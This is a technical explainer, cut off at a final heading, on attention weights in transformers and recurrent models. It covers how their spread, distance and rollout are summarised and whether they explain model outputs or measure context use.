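# Attention Weights as Evidence of Context Use and as Explanations of Model Behaviour

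## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

Nearly all current language models use attention, a computation that lets a neural network processing one position in a text draw on information from other positions. For each position it processes, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and set how heavily each position counts in a weighted sum. The weights are easy to extract, and each corresponds to a specific position in the text, so researchers have used them as evidence of which words led a model to an output and how much of the available text a model uses. Researchers disagree about whether the weights can support either use.

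These networks are sequence models, which take an ordered list of items and produce an output such as a translation, a category or a prediction of the next item. In text, the items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A language model uses a series of tokens, called its context, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers also use "context" more narrowly to mean a document or some earlier sentences that accompany a question.

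### The computation, step by step

In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A useful internal representation of "it" should therefore contain information about both nouns, and attention adds that information.

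Each token enters the computation as a vector, a list of numbers $x_i$. An attention head, the basic unit of attention, multiplies that vector by three matrices whose entries come from training:

$$q_i = x_iW^Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW^K, \qquad v_i = x_iW^V$$

The query $q_i$ stands for position $i$ as the one that receives information. The key $k_j$ stands for position $j$ as a possible source, and the value vector $v_j$ is the material that position $j$ supplies if the head draws on it. The head compares the query with every key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions:

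$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the divisor because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Very large scores leave the next step with gradients too small for effective training.

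That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The output of the head at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is about 67% of the first value vector plus 24% of the second and 9% of the third. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.67 therefore reflects how a position scored relative to the others, not how relevant it is in absolute terms.

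The third position in the example has a score of 0 but still gets 9% of the attention weight. What that 9% adds to the output depends on the position's value vector. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use this in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* to suppress a word inside a model. They set the word's key and value to zero in every layer, so its position still receives attention weight but adds nothing to the output.

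### Heads, layers and the mask

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Its attention is mostly self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The original model had eight heads per layer and two stacks of six layers, an encoder for the source text and a decoder for the output. Jurafsky and Martin describe language models with 12 to 96 or more layers. After the heads, each layer applies a feedforward network to every position separately, so only attention carries information between positions.

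Each layer adds its result to the vectors it receives through a residual connection, so a token's own information can reach later layers without passing through any attention weight. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at each position a "residual stream", which heads read from and write to. They also point out that a head's attention weights, which are computed from queries and keys, determine only which positions it takes information from. The value and output matrices separately determine what information it moves.

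Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every position after the current token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. The first token can then attend only to itself, always with weight 1, and the hundredth token can divide its attention among a hundred positions.

### One attention layer over a recurrent network

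Attention is older than the transformer, and much of the debate about attention as explanation concerns the recurrent models that used it first. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward from each step to the next. Before attention, recurrent translation models encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network and kept one vector per source word instead. For each word of the translation, a small feedforward network scored all the source vectors against the decoder's current state, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the vectors. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the change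 raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

Each source vector was formed by concatenating the states of two recurrent networks, one running forward through the sentence and one backward. It therefore held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near its own position. From the start, the weight on position $j$ applied to a summary centred on word $j$, and only loosely to the word itself.

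The papers that opened the dispute over attention as explanation used a close relative of this design for classifying texts. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, and their critics Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, both worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network built from "long short-term memory" units, which preserve information over longer stretches than simple recurrent units can. The BiLSTM turns a text of $T$ tokens into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. One attention layer computes one set of weights over them, and a final layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum:

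$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The hidden states themselves serve as the value vectors, and everything the prediction depends on has to pass through this one sum.

A transformer produces far more attention weights than Jain and Wallace's recurrent model. The film reviews in one of their datasets average 179 tokens, so their model produces about 179 weights per review. The encoder of the original transformer has 48 heads, each computing a weight for every pair of positions, and would produce about 1.5 million for the same text. Getting a single heatmap from a transformer requires choosing a head and a layer, or averaging over them, while the recurrent model requires no such choice. Transformer weights are also harder to interpret above the first layer, where the vector at the position of "chicken" already contains information from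 other positions and a head's weights may depend on what heads in lower layers added there. Elhage and colleagues conclude that, in transformers made only of attention layers, the weights are straightforward to interpret when heads act in isolation but can mislead when heads work in combination. Results from a one-layer recurrent classifier, whichever side they favour, therefore do not carry over to a 96-layer model without further argument.

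### From alignment maps to explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues printed their weights as grids, with the English source words along one side and the French output along the other. Lighter squares marked larger weights. Most light squares lay on the diagonal, since the two languages mostly keep the same word order, but they moved off it where the order differed. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" was on "Area", two words further along, and the weights for the next words moved back one word at a time. In another sample, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme" and drew on both English words to produce "l'", which makes sense because choosing between le, la, les and l' in French requires knowing the noun.

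The grid of attention weights is appealing as an explanation because it comes from the model's own computation, assigns one number to each pair of words, and matches what a bilingual reader expects. Bahdanau and colleagues read it as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. They showed grids for four sentences, three of them picked at random from short test sentences without unknown words, and judged the grids by whether they agreed with intuition. Such agreement doesn't establish whether deleting "Area" from the source would make "zone" disappear from the translation.

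Later work continued to read attention weights this way. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and observed that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook example, the model gives "chicken" and "road" high weights when it processes "it", which they call a sensible result. Researchers made more ambitious explanatory claims once they applied attention to classification. Jain and Wallace's impression is that work on translation seldom stresses interpretability. In translation, the grid of weights can be treated as a word alignment, which translators already had a use for. A film review has no second text to align with, so a heatmap over its words is hard to read as anything but an explanation of the model's classification. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the model rates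 a review as clearly negative, with a score of 0.01, and gives a large weight to the word "waste". A reader would naturally conclude that "waste" was largely responsible for the score. Jain and Wallace point out that this conclusion assumes inputs with high weights are responsible for the output, and report that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested that assumption.

### Context reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

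Testing that assumption requires a standard that does not come from the weights. One such standard is context reliance, which is how much a model's output would change if someone removed or altered the context. Measuring this counterfactual quantity takes at least two runs of the model, whereas attention weights come from one.

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, measure it word by word. They let a model translate a sentence with the preceding sentences available, then run the model again without those sentences, forcing it through the same translation, and compare the probability of each word in the two runs. In their example the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with the context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. The feminine pronoun depends on the earlier text. For a complete answer $y$ of $n$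 tokens, *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses the average difference per token in log-probability between the full context $c$ and an empty one, which comes to:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{P(y \mid c)}{P(y \mid \varnothing)}$$

Here $P(y \mid c)$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer when it has the context. A gap $G$ of zero means the answer is as probable without the document as with it. This can happen even when the document contains the answer, because the model may have learned it in training. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted examples that should be needed to solve linguistic puzzles, and found that models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly.

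The result depends on what one removes. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either may change little, while deleting both changes a great deal. Jiang and colleagues made much smaller deletions, removing single words from a model's written reasoning and recording the effect on the next word. In one case, deleting an "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%. "Significant", at 12.1%, then became the most likely next word.

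The same case shows the difference between two qualities people want from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A faithful explanation of why the model chose "complete" would have to mention the "and", which a plausible one would probably leave out because the word has no bearing on the question the model was answering. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

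They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. By this standard, the translation grids of 2014 are evidence of plausibility. Sarti and colleagues likewise measure plausibility by agreement with human annotators, and they avoid the word "faithfulness" because researchers use it in too many senses.

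### Two claims to keep apart

Using attention weights to explain a particular output assumes that individual weights show which tokens produced it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the term "token attribution" for the task of finding the tokens that influenced a model to generate a given sequence. A suitable test of the assumption is to change or remove particular tokens in one input and check whether the tokens with large weights were the ones that affected the output.

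The other claim is that attention spread, meaning how widely the weights are distributed over positions, shows how much context a model uses overall. It involves comparing heads, models or many inputs, without needing to identify any single token. For instance, *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the average distance over which they attend and labels them global or local.

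Either claim could be true without the other. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, swapping the first two weights leaves them exactly as concentrated but makes a different token appear responsible for the output. Weights could also rank the tokens of every input correctly without showing how much the context matters in total, because the softmax makes them add up to 1 however much the output depends on the context.

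Support for the claim about spread therefore has to come from outside the weights. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* provides some by switching off either the global or the local heads while the model fills in blanks in a text. Losing the global heads did more damage than losing the local ones, and the difference grew as the relevant evidence lay further from the blank. So in that kind of model, attention distance helps identify the heads that carry distant information. The experiment cannot show whether a model whose attention reaches further on average also relies more on its context, because that requires a comparison between models.

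## How attention weights become measures of context use

Transformers produce far more attention weights than anyone can read, so researchers who want to know how much context a model uses first summarize the weights. They choose a formula to summarize each set of weights, then decide how to combine the results over positions, heads and layers. Either choice can change which head or model appears to use more context.

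### Measuring the spread of one set of weights

The most common summary is entropy, a measure from information theory. For a head that gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one position has all the weight and reaches a maximum of $\ln n$ when $n$ positions have equal weights. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.80 and four others 0.05 each. The large weight adds 0.18 nats and each small one 0.15, for a total of about 0.78. The four small weights make up a fifth of the attention but about three quarters of the entropy.

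Two rescaled versions of the entropy are easier to interpret. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, here $\ln 5$ or 1.61, gives a normalised entropy of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the exponential, $e^H$, gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many equally weighted tokens would produce the same entropy. Here it is about 2.2. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), a paper on attention over very long inputs, uses this relation to estimate how many tokens a model attends to.

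Another effective number comes from the squares of the weights:

$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j^2}$$

Squaring turns 0.05 into 0.0025, so small weights contribute little, and the result for the same head is only about 1.5. Physicists call the sum of squares the inverse participation ratio. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) models tokens as interacting particles and uses this ratio to detect when attention collapses onto a few targets. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) reports it alongside normalised entropy.

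A simpler method is to count how many of the largest weights are needed to reach a fixed share of the total. *SUS backprop* (2025) sets the share at 90% and calls the count "attention spread", while *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) sets it at 75%. For the example head, the count is three tokens at 90% and one at 75%.

| Weights on five tokens | Entropy (nats) | Entropy ÷ maximum | Effective number | Inverse sum of squares | Tokens holding 90% |
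|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.20 on each | 1.61 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The head in the first row spreads its attention more widely than the head in the second row when measured by entropy, but less widely when measured by the inverse sum of squares. The results differ because the formulas give different importance to small weights. The attention weights alone are not enough to determine how much small weights should count, because a small weight on a large value vector may add more to the output than a large weight on a small vector.

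### Distance and share

All the measures in the table stay the same if the weights trade places. To find out how far back a head reaches, researchers use the mean attention distance, which weights each distance by the attention it receives:

$$D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

If the example head puts its 0.80 on the current token and 0.05 on each of the four before it, the mean distance is 0.5 tokens. If the 0.80 is on the farthest of the five instead, the mean distance is 3.5. The entropy is 0.78 nats in both cases. Different attention patterns can also have the same mean distance. A head at position 101 that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text has a mean distance of 50, the same as a head that attends only to the token 50 places back.

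Researchers who care about one part of the input, such as a retrieved document, can add up the weight that falls on it. For a segment $S$, the share is $\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}$. The trouble is that a long segment collects a lot of weight merely by being long. Lookback Lens, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024 for detecting hallucinations (statements that the source does not support), uses averages to correct for length. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, it takes the mean weight per prompt token, $\bar{A}_p$, and the mean weight per token of the response so far, $\bar{A}_r$, and computes for each head

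$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

Suppose 900 prompt tokens receive 60% of the weight and 100 response tokens receive 40%. The prompt's share is 0.60, but $\rho$ is only 0.14, because the average response token gets six times as much weight as the average prompt token. Depending on the measure, a reader could report that the same head attends mostly to the prompt or mostly to the response.

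A measure's name does not reliably show what it computes. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) also computes a "lookback ratio", but defines it as the share of weight on all previous tokens, whether they belong to the prompt or the response. Under a causal mask, this equals 1 minus the weight the current token gives itself. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) divides the weight on each retrieved token by the total weight on the retrieved text, to remove noise from delimiters and other tokens outside it. This also discards the total, so a head that gives the retrieved text 90% of its weight and one that gives it 1% can have identical ratios. The measure can therefore rank tokens within the retrieved text but cannot show how much weight the head gives that text as a whole.

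### Why longer contexts raise entropy

A causal mask lets position $i$ attend to $i$ positions, including itself, so the maximum entropy of its attention weights is $\ln i$. That is 0 at the first token, 2.3 nats at the tenth and 6.9 at the thousandth. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over all available positions would triple its entropy between the tenth token and the thousandth without any change in behaviour. The same problem arises in translation without a mask, because longer source sentences have more positions to attend to. *Modeling Concentrated Cross-Attention for Neural Machine Translation with Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) reports that entropy rises with sentence length and concludes that ordinary attention disperses easily on long sentences, but some of that rise may come from the higher maximum.

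The usual remedy is to divide the entropy by its maximum at each position. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, do this to compare language models trained on the same texts in different token orders. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, do it to compare the tokens of a model's written reasoning. Normalising creates the opposite distortion for heads with a fixed reach, because their normalised entropy falls at later positions. A head that always divides its attention equally among the last four tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.50 at position 16 and 0.25 at position 256. The effective number is the better measure of how many tokens a head attends to. Normalised entropy only measures how close the head is to attending equally to all available tokens.

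Li and colleagues also tried raw entropy, entropy over only the largest weights, and entropy over the first 256 visible positions. The difference between tokens with concentrated and diffuse attention remained under these definitions, but results based on distance were less stable. The tokens with the most concentrated attention by normalised entropy could attend slightly farther back than the others, because their attention fell on a few salient positions in a long text.

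### Averaging over heads and layers

Suppose one head puts all its weight on "chicken" and another puts all of its weight on "road". Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. If a researcher averages the weights first, each word gets 0.5 and the entropy is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Both results are correct, but the first describes the individual heads and the second describes the layer as a whole, which attends to two words.

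Averaging the heads' weights and then computing the entropy never gives a lower value than computing each head's entropy and then averaging, because entropy is concave. The gap measures how much the heads differ in where they attend, and it can be large. If twelve heads each put all their weight on a different token, the mean of their entropies is 0, while the entropy of their averaged weights is 2.48 nats.

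Effective numbers can also be averaged across heads in several ways, which give different results. Suppose one head attends to a single token and another spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, including that one. The mean of their effective numbers is 50.5, while the exponential of their mean entropy is 10. Averaging the two heads' weights first and then computing the effective number gives about 19. A paper that reports only "the average number of attended tokens" could mean any of these.

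Papers differ in how they combine heads and layers when computing entropy. Li and colleagues pool the weights of all heads in one middle layer before computing entropy, whereas Luo and colleagues compute normalised entropy for each head and then average. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) computes entropy for every head in every layer and takes either the minimum or the mean, because it was not clear in advance which head would best predict translation quality. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages over positions and heads but sums over layers, so a model with more layers gets a higher total even if each layer behaves the same way.

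Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes some heads whose entropy stays close to zero for every query and others whose entropy keeps changing, so the mean entropy describes neither kind. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared ten correct and ten incorrect answers from Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and found differences in particular heads that largely disappeared in the average over all heads. Twenty answers is a small sample, but there is no reason to expect a signal in a few heads to survive averaging with hundreds of others.

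### Tracing weights back to the input

Averaging over layers also ignores their order, so it does not account for the mixing of information between positions that makes weights above the first layer hard to interpret. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways of tracing the weights back to the input tokens, called attention rollout and attention flow.

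Rollout starts from the matrix of attention weights $W$ in each layer, averaged over heads. To represent the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward, it mixes that matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Each product gives the share that travels along one path from an input token to an upper position, and the matrix multiplication adds up all the paths. Consider three tokens and two layers, with one row for each receiving position. In the first layer, let

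$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, let the third token have weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which become 0, 0.4 and 0.6 after the adjustment. Its rollout is therefore 0.4 times the second row of $A_1$ plus 0.6 times the third:

$$0.4\,(0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 0.6\,(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.16,\ 0.36,\ 0.48)$$

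The third token's attention weight on the first is 0 in both layers, but rollout assigns the first token a 16% share. That share comes through the second position, which receives information from the first token in layer 1 and passes it to the third in layer 2.

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could pass from each input token to the upper position. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. The only route from the first token has capacities of 0.4 and 0.4, so its flow is 0.4. The second token can send 0.4 through the second position and 0.2 through the third, for a total of 0.6, and the third token can also send 0.6. The flows add up to 1.6 because the method computes each token's maximum separately. Rollout ranks the third token first, while flow ranks the second and third equally. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency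 in real models, where flow usually picked out a group of tokens without distinguishing sharply between them.

They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It had six layers with eight heads each and was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and checked whether tokens with larger attention scores also produced larger changes. They also compared the attention scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's vector. The figures below are mean rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

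| | Blanking out, layer 1 | Blanking out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow both clearly beat raw weights on the blanking-out test. But the raw weights of the first layer, before any mixing, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Rollout's advantage is therefore mainly over raw weights from higher layers, whose correlations were slightly below zero in layers 3 and 4. Results also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4. The success did not carry over to DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. On 100 examples of sentiment classification, its final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for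 flow, all too low to be much use for explaining a prediction.

These tests used encoders, where every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with a causal mask, rollout and attention flow would both favour early tokens, because the first token can attend only to itself and so keeps any share that reaches it. If every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.2 in each layer, rollout assigns that token 10% after one layer and 92% after 24. *AtMan* (2023), which adapted rollout to generative models, found large artefacts at the other end of the input, on the last two image patches, and suggested the mask as a possible cause. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures how the output changes. *AtMan* did not evaluate attention flow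 because it required too much computation for large language models. Abnar and Zuidema estimated that this computation grows with the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the text multiplies it by sixteen.

Depth brings a further problem. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout as a product of matrices whose rows each add up to 1. They measure the largest difference between any two rows $p_i$ and $p_k$ with the Dobrushin coefficient:

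$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |p_{ij}-p_{kj}|$$

When $\kappa$ is close to 0, all rows are nearly the same, so rollout ranks the inputs almost identically for every receiving position. In Biccari and colleagues' models, which predict age from blood chemistry and other measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Rollout agreed with SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction, on some of the top-ranked variables, but only weakly over the full ranking. Biccari and colleagues recommend rollout for describing how attention spreads through a network, but reject it as a faithful attribution because it leaves out value vectors and feedforward networks.

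Researchers still use attention rollout, especially for images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and notes that the resulting map does not depend on the class being explained. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the attention heads instead of averaging them equally.

### Models without softmax weights

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention weights to summarise. They read a sequence from left to right and carry information forward in a state $h_t$ of fixed size. In Mamba, the matrices that update and read this state depend on the input:

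$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write out the recurrence step by step and collect the terms that belong to each input. The output at position $i$ turns out to be a weighted sum of the inputs up to $i$, with the coefficients

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\right)\bar{B}_j$$

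Ali and colleagues call these coefficients hidden attention. The product is the part of input $j$ that remains after all the updates between $j$ and $i$. Mean distance and segment share have natural counterparts here. Spread measures such as entropy are meaningful only after the coefficients are converted, because without a softmax they can be negative and need not add up to 1. Ali and colleagues take absolute values and rescale them when they draw their maps. With coefficients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, this makes the first two inputs look like the main contributors, even if they nearly cancel each other.

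Mamba also has many more matrices to average than a transformer, because each channel of a layer, meaning each entry of the vectors it processes, has its own. A small vision version has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 heads in a similar transformer. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels, add the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers, as in rollout.

Ali and colleagues tested the maps on the ImageNet image collection by blacking out pixels in order of supposed relevance and averaging the model's accuracy with 10% to 90% of the image removed. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, Mamba scored 18.8 with rollout and 17.3 with raw hidden attention. When they removed the least relevant first, where higher is better, it scored 41.9 with rollout and 34.0 with raw hidden attention. The hidden weights therefore carry some information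 about which pixels matter, but neither way of combining them is better on both tests. Ali and colleagues advise against using the scores to call one architecture more explainable than another, because they suspect that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. Others have since used the idea, including *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies it to a model that assesses how proteins fit together.

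### What early studies inferred from spread

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used entropy to examine whether attention is just word alignment. They trained recurrent models to translate German into English and compared the attention weights with human alignments of 508 sentences. When the model produced a noun, 68% of the attention fell on the aligned German word, and entropy was among the lowest of all parts of speech. For verbs, the share was 49% and entropy was higher, although human annotators aligned both nouns and verbs with only slightly more than one German word on average. The rest of the attention for verbs went largely to adverbs, punctuation, auxiliaries, subjects and objects.

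The model nevertheless predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs its errors had little to do with how concentrated the attention was. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly requires attention to other parts of the sentence. Their results show that diffuse attention is not a sign of failure, but they don't establish that the model needed the subject or the adverb, because nobody removed those words to see whether the verb changed.

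*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) compared an ordinary transformer with one that had no encoder, so its decoder could attend only to word embeddings, which are vectors that carry no information from the surrounding words. Attention had higher entropy in every layer of the model without an encoder. This is probably because an encoder adds context to each source vector, which lets the decoder get information about several words from one position. Low entropy may therefore mean either that a model uses little context or that an earlier layer has already collected it.

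Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured distance and entropy for every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of the weight on average and seemed to serve as a default target. Mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers, and they inferred that these layers capture longer-range relationships. Heads with more diffuse attention tended to have greater mean distances, with a correlation of 0.61. However, the head with the greatest mean distance, 14.2 tokens or about half an average sentence, had an entropy of only 0.41 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 1.5 tokens. It linked words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart. Many heads in the first two layers had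 long mean distances because they spread their attention widely. A long distance is therefore better evidence of a long-range relationship when entropy is low.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer, made attention distance a standard measure for images. The model cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. The mean distance over which a head attends resembles the receptive field of a convolutional network, the area of the image that affects one of its units. Convolutional networks start with small receptive fields, but some heads of the vision transformer attended to most of the image in the lowest layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took this as proof that the model uses its ability to combine information from across the whole image.

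That goes beyond what the measurement shows, since a head with nearly uniform weights has a long mean distance whether or not the distant patches affect the classification. They had better evidence for what the short-range heads do. Strongly local attention in the low layers became less pronounced when a convolutional network processed the image first, which suggests that those heads serve the same function as early convolutions. They also found that mean distance grows with depth. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that both distance and entropy grow with depth in a standard vision transformer. In a version that shrinks its grid of patches with depth, both measures fell in the deep layers because there were fewer patches to attend to.

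### How researchers use the measures now

Much of the recent work uses the spread of attention weights to save computation. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* found that in a context of 4,000 tokens, a small number of tokens receive 75% of the last token's attention, especially in deeper layers, and uses this to process very long texts on ordinary hardware. *SUS backprop* skips most small weights when it computes gradients during training. Both uses require only that ignoring small weights does little harm, which engineers can check directly, whether or not attention explains the model's behaviour.

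Li and colleagues use attention entropy to study which tokens a model should learn from. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they updated the model only on the 20% of response tokens with the most concentrated attention, training was stable but levelled off early. When they used the 20% with the most diffuse attention, five of eight runs collapsed. Emphasising concentrated tokens first and diffuse ones later raised the average score on four benchmarks from 34.4 to as much as 37.4. Attention entropy was only weakly correlated (−0.19) with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so it provides useful information that output probabilities do not. But the experiment is about learning, and Li and colleagues explicitly do not treat entropy as a measure of a token's importance.

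Entropy is more often interpreted as a measure of context use, but that interpretation is less secure. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports mean entropies of 2.40 nats for a Gemma model and 1.81 for a DeepSeek model on a test of truthfulness, or about 11 effective tokens against 6, and describes Gemma as having a broader scanning strategy. The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so the figures are not quite comparable. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) finds that entropy in Meta's OPT-1.3B falls from 3.91 nats in the first layer to 0.79 near the last, or from about 50 effective tokens to about 2, and interprets this as gradual refinement. The translation model without an encoder suggests a less interesting possibility, that the upper layers attend to only a few positions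 because the lower layers have already moved the relevant information there.

Researchers looking for hallucinations disagree about whether diffuse attention (high entropy) or focused attention (low entropy) is the warning sign. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found more diffuse attention in the hallucinated answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and interprets this as a sign that the models were failing to share context between tokens. *What are Models Thinking about?* suggests that low entropy could mean too much focus on particular tokens, which might lead to hallucination. In research on human reading, *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes diffuse attention as a possible sign that several candidates from the context are competing for retrieval. Any of these interpretations could be right for some task, but interpreting a given entropy then requires evidence about that task.

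The share of attention on the prompt has a more obvious link to context use. Chuang and colleagues, whose method is called Lookback Lens, found that it helps predict hallucinations, but it is not reliable everywhere. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Lookback Lens consistently had the lowest F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the methods compared. It tended to label every token as not hallucinated, and seemed to struggle particularly with long inputs.

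Two controlled experiments show how poorly the spread of attention can indicate useful context. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some in normal order and some with the tokens scrambled by a fixed rule. The models trained on scrambled text had more diffuse attention, especially in the early and middle layers, and predicted their texts less well. Untrained models had the most diffuse attention, close to the maximum possible. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which a token carries little information about tokens more than a few steps away. Although the transformers' attention weights added up to 1 at every position, they reached the same loss as matching networks that had no attention layers and so had no access to other tokens.

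## What the mathematics of attention allows the weights to show

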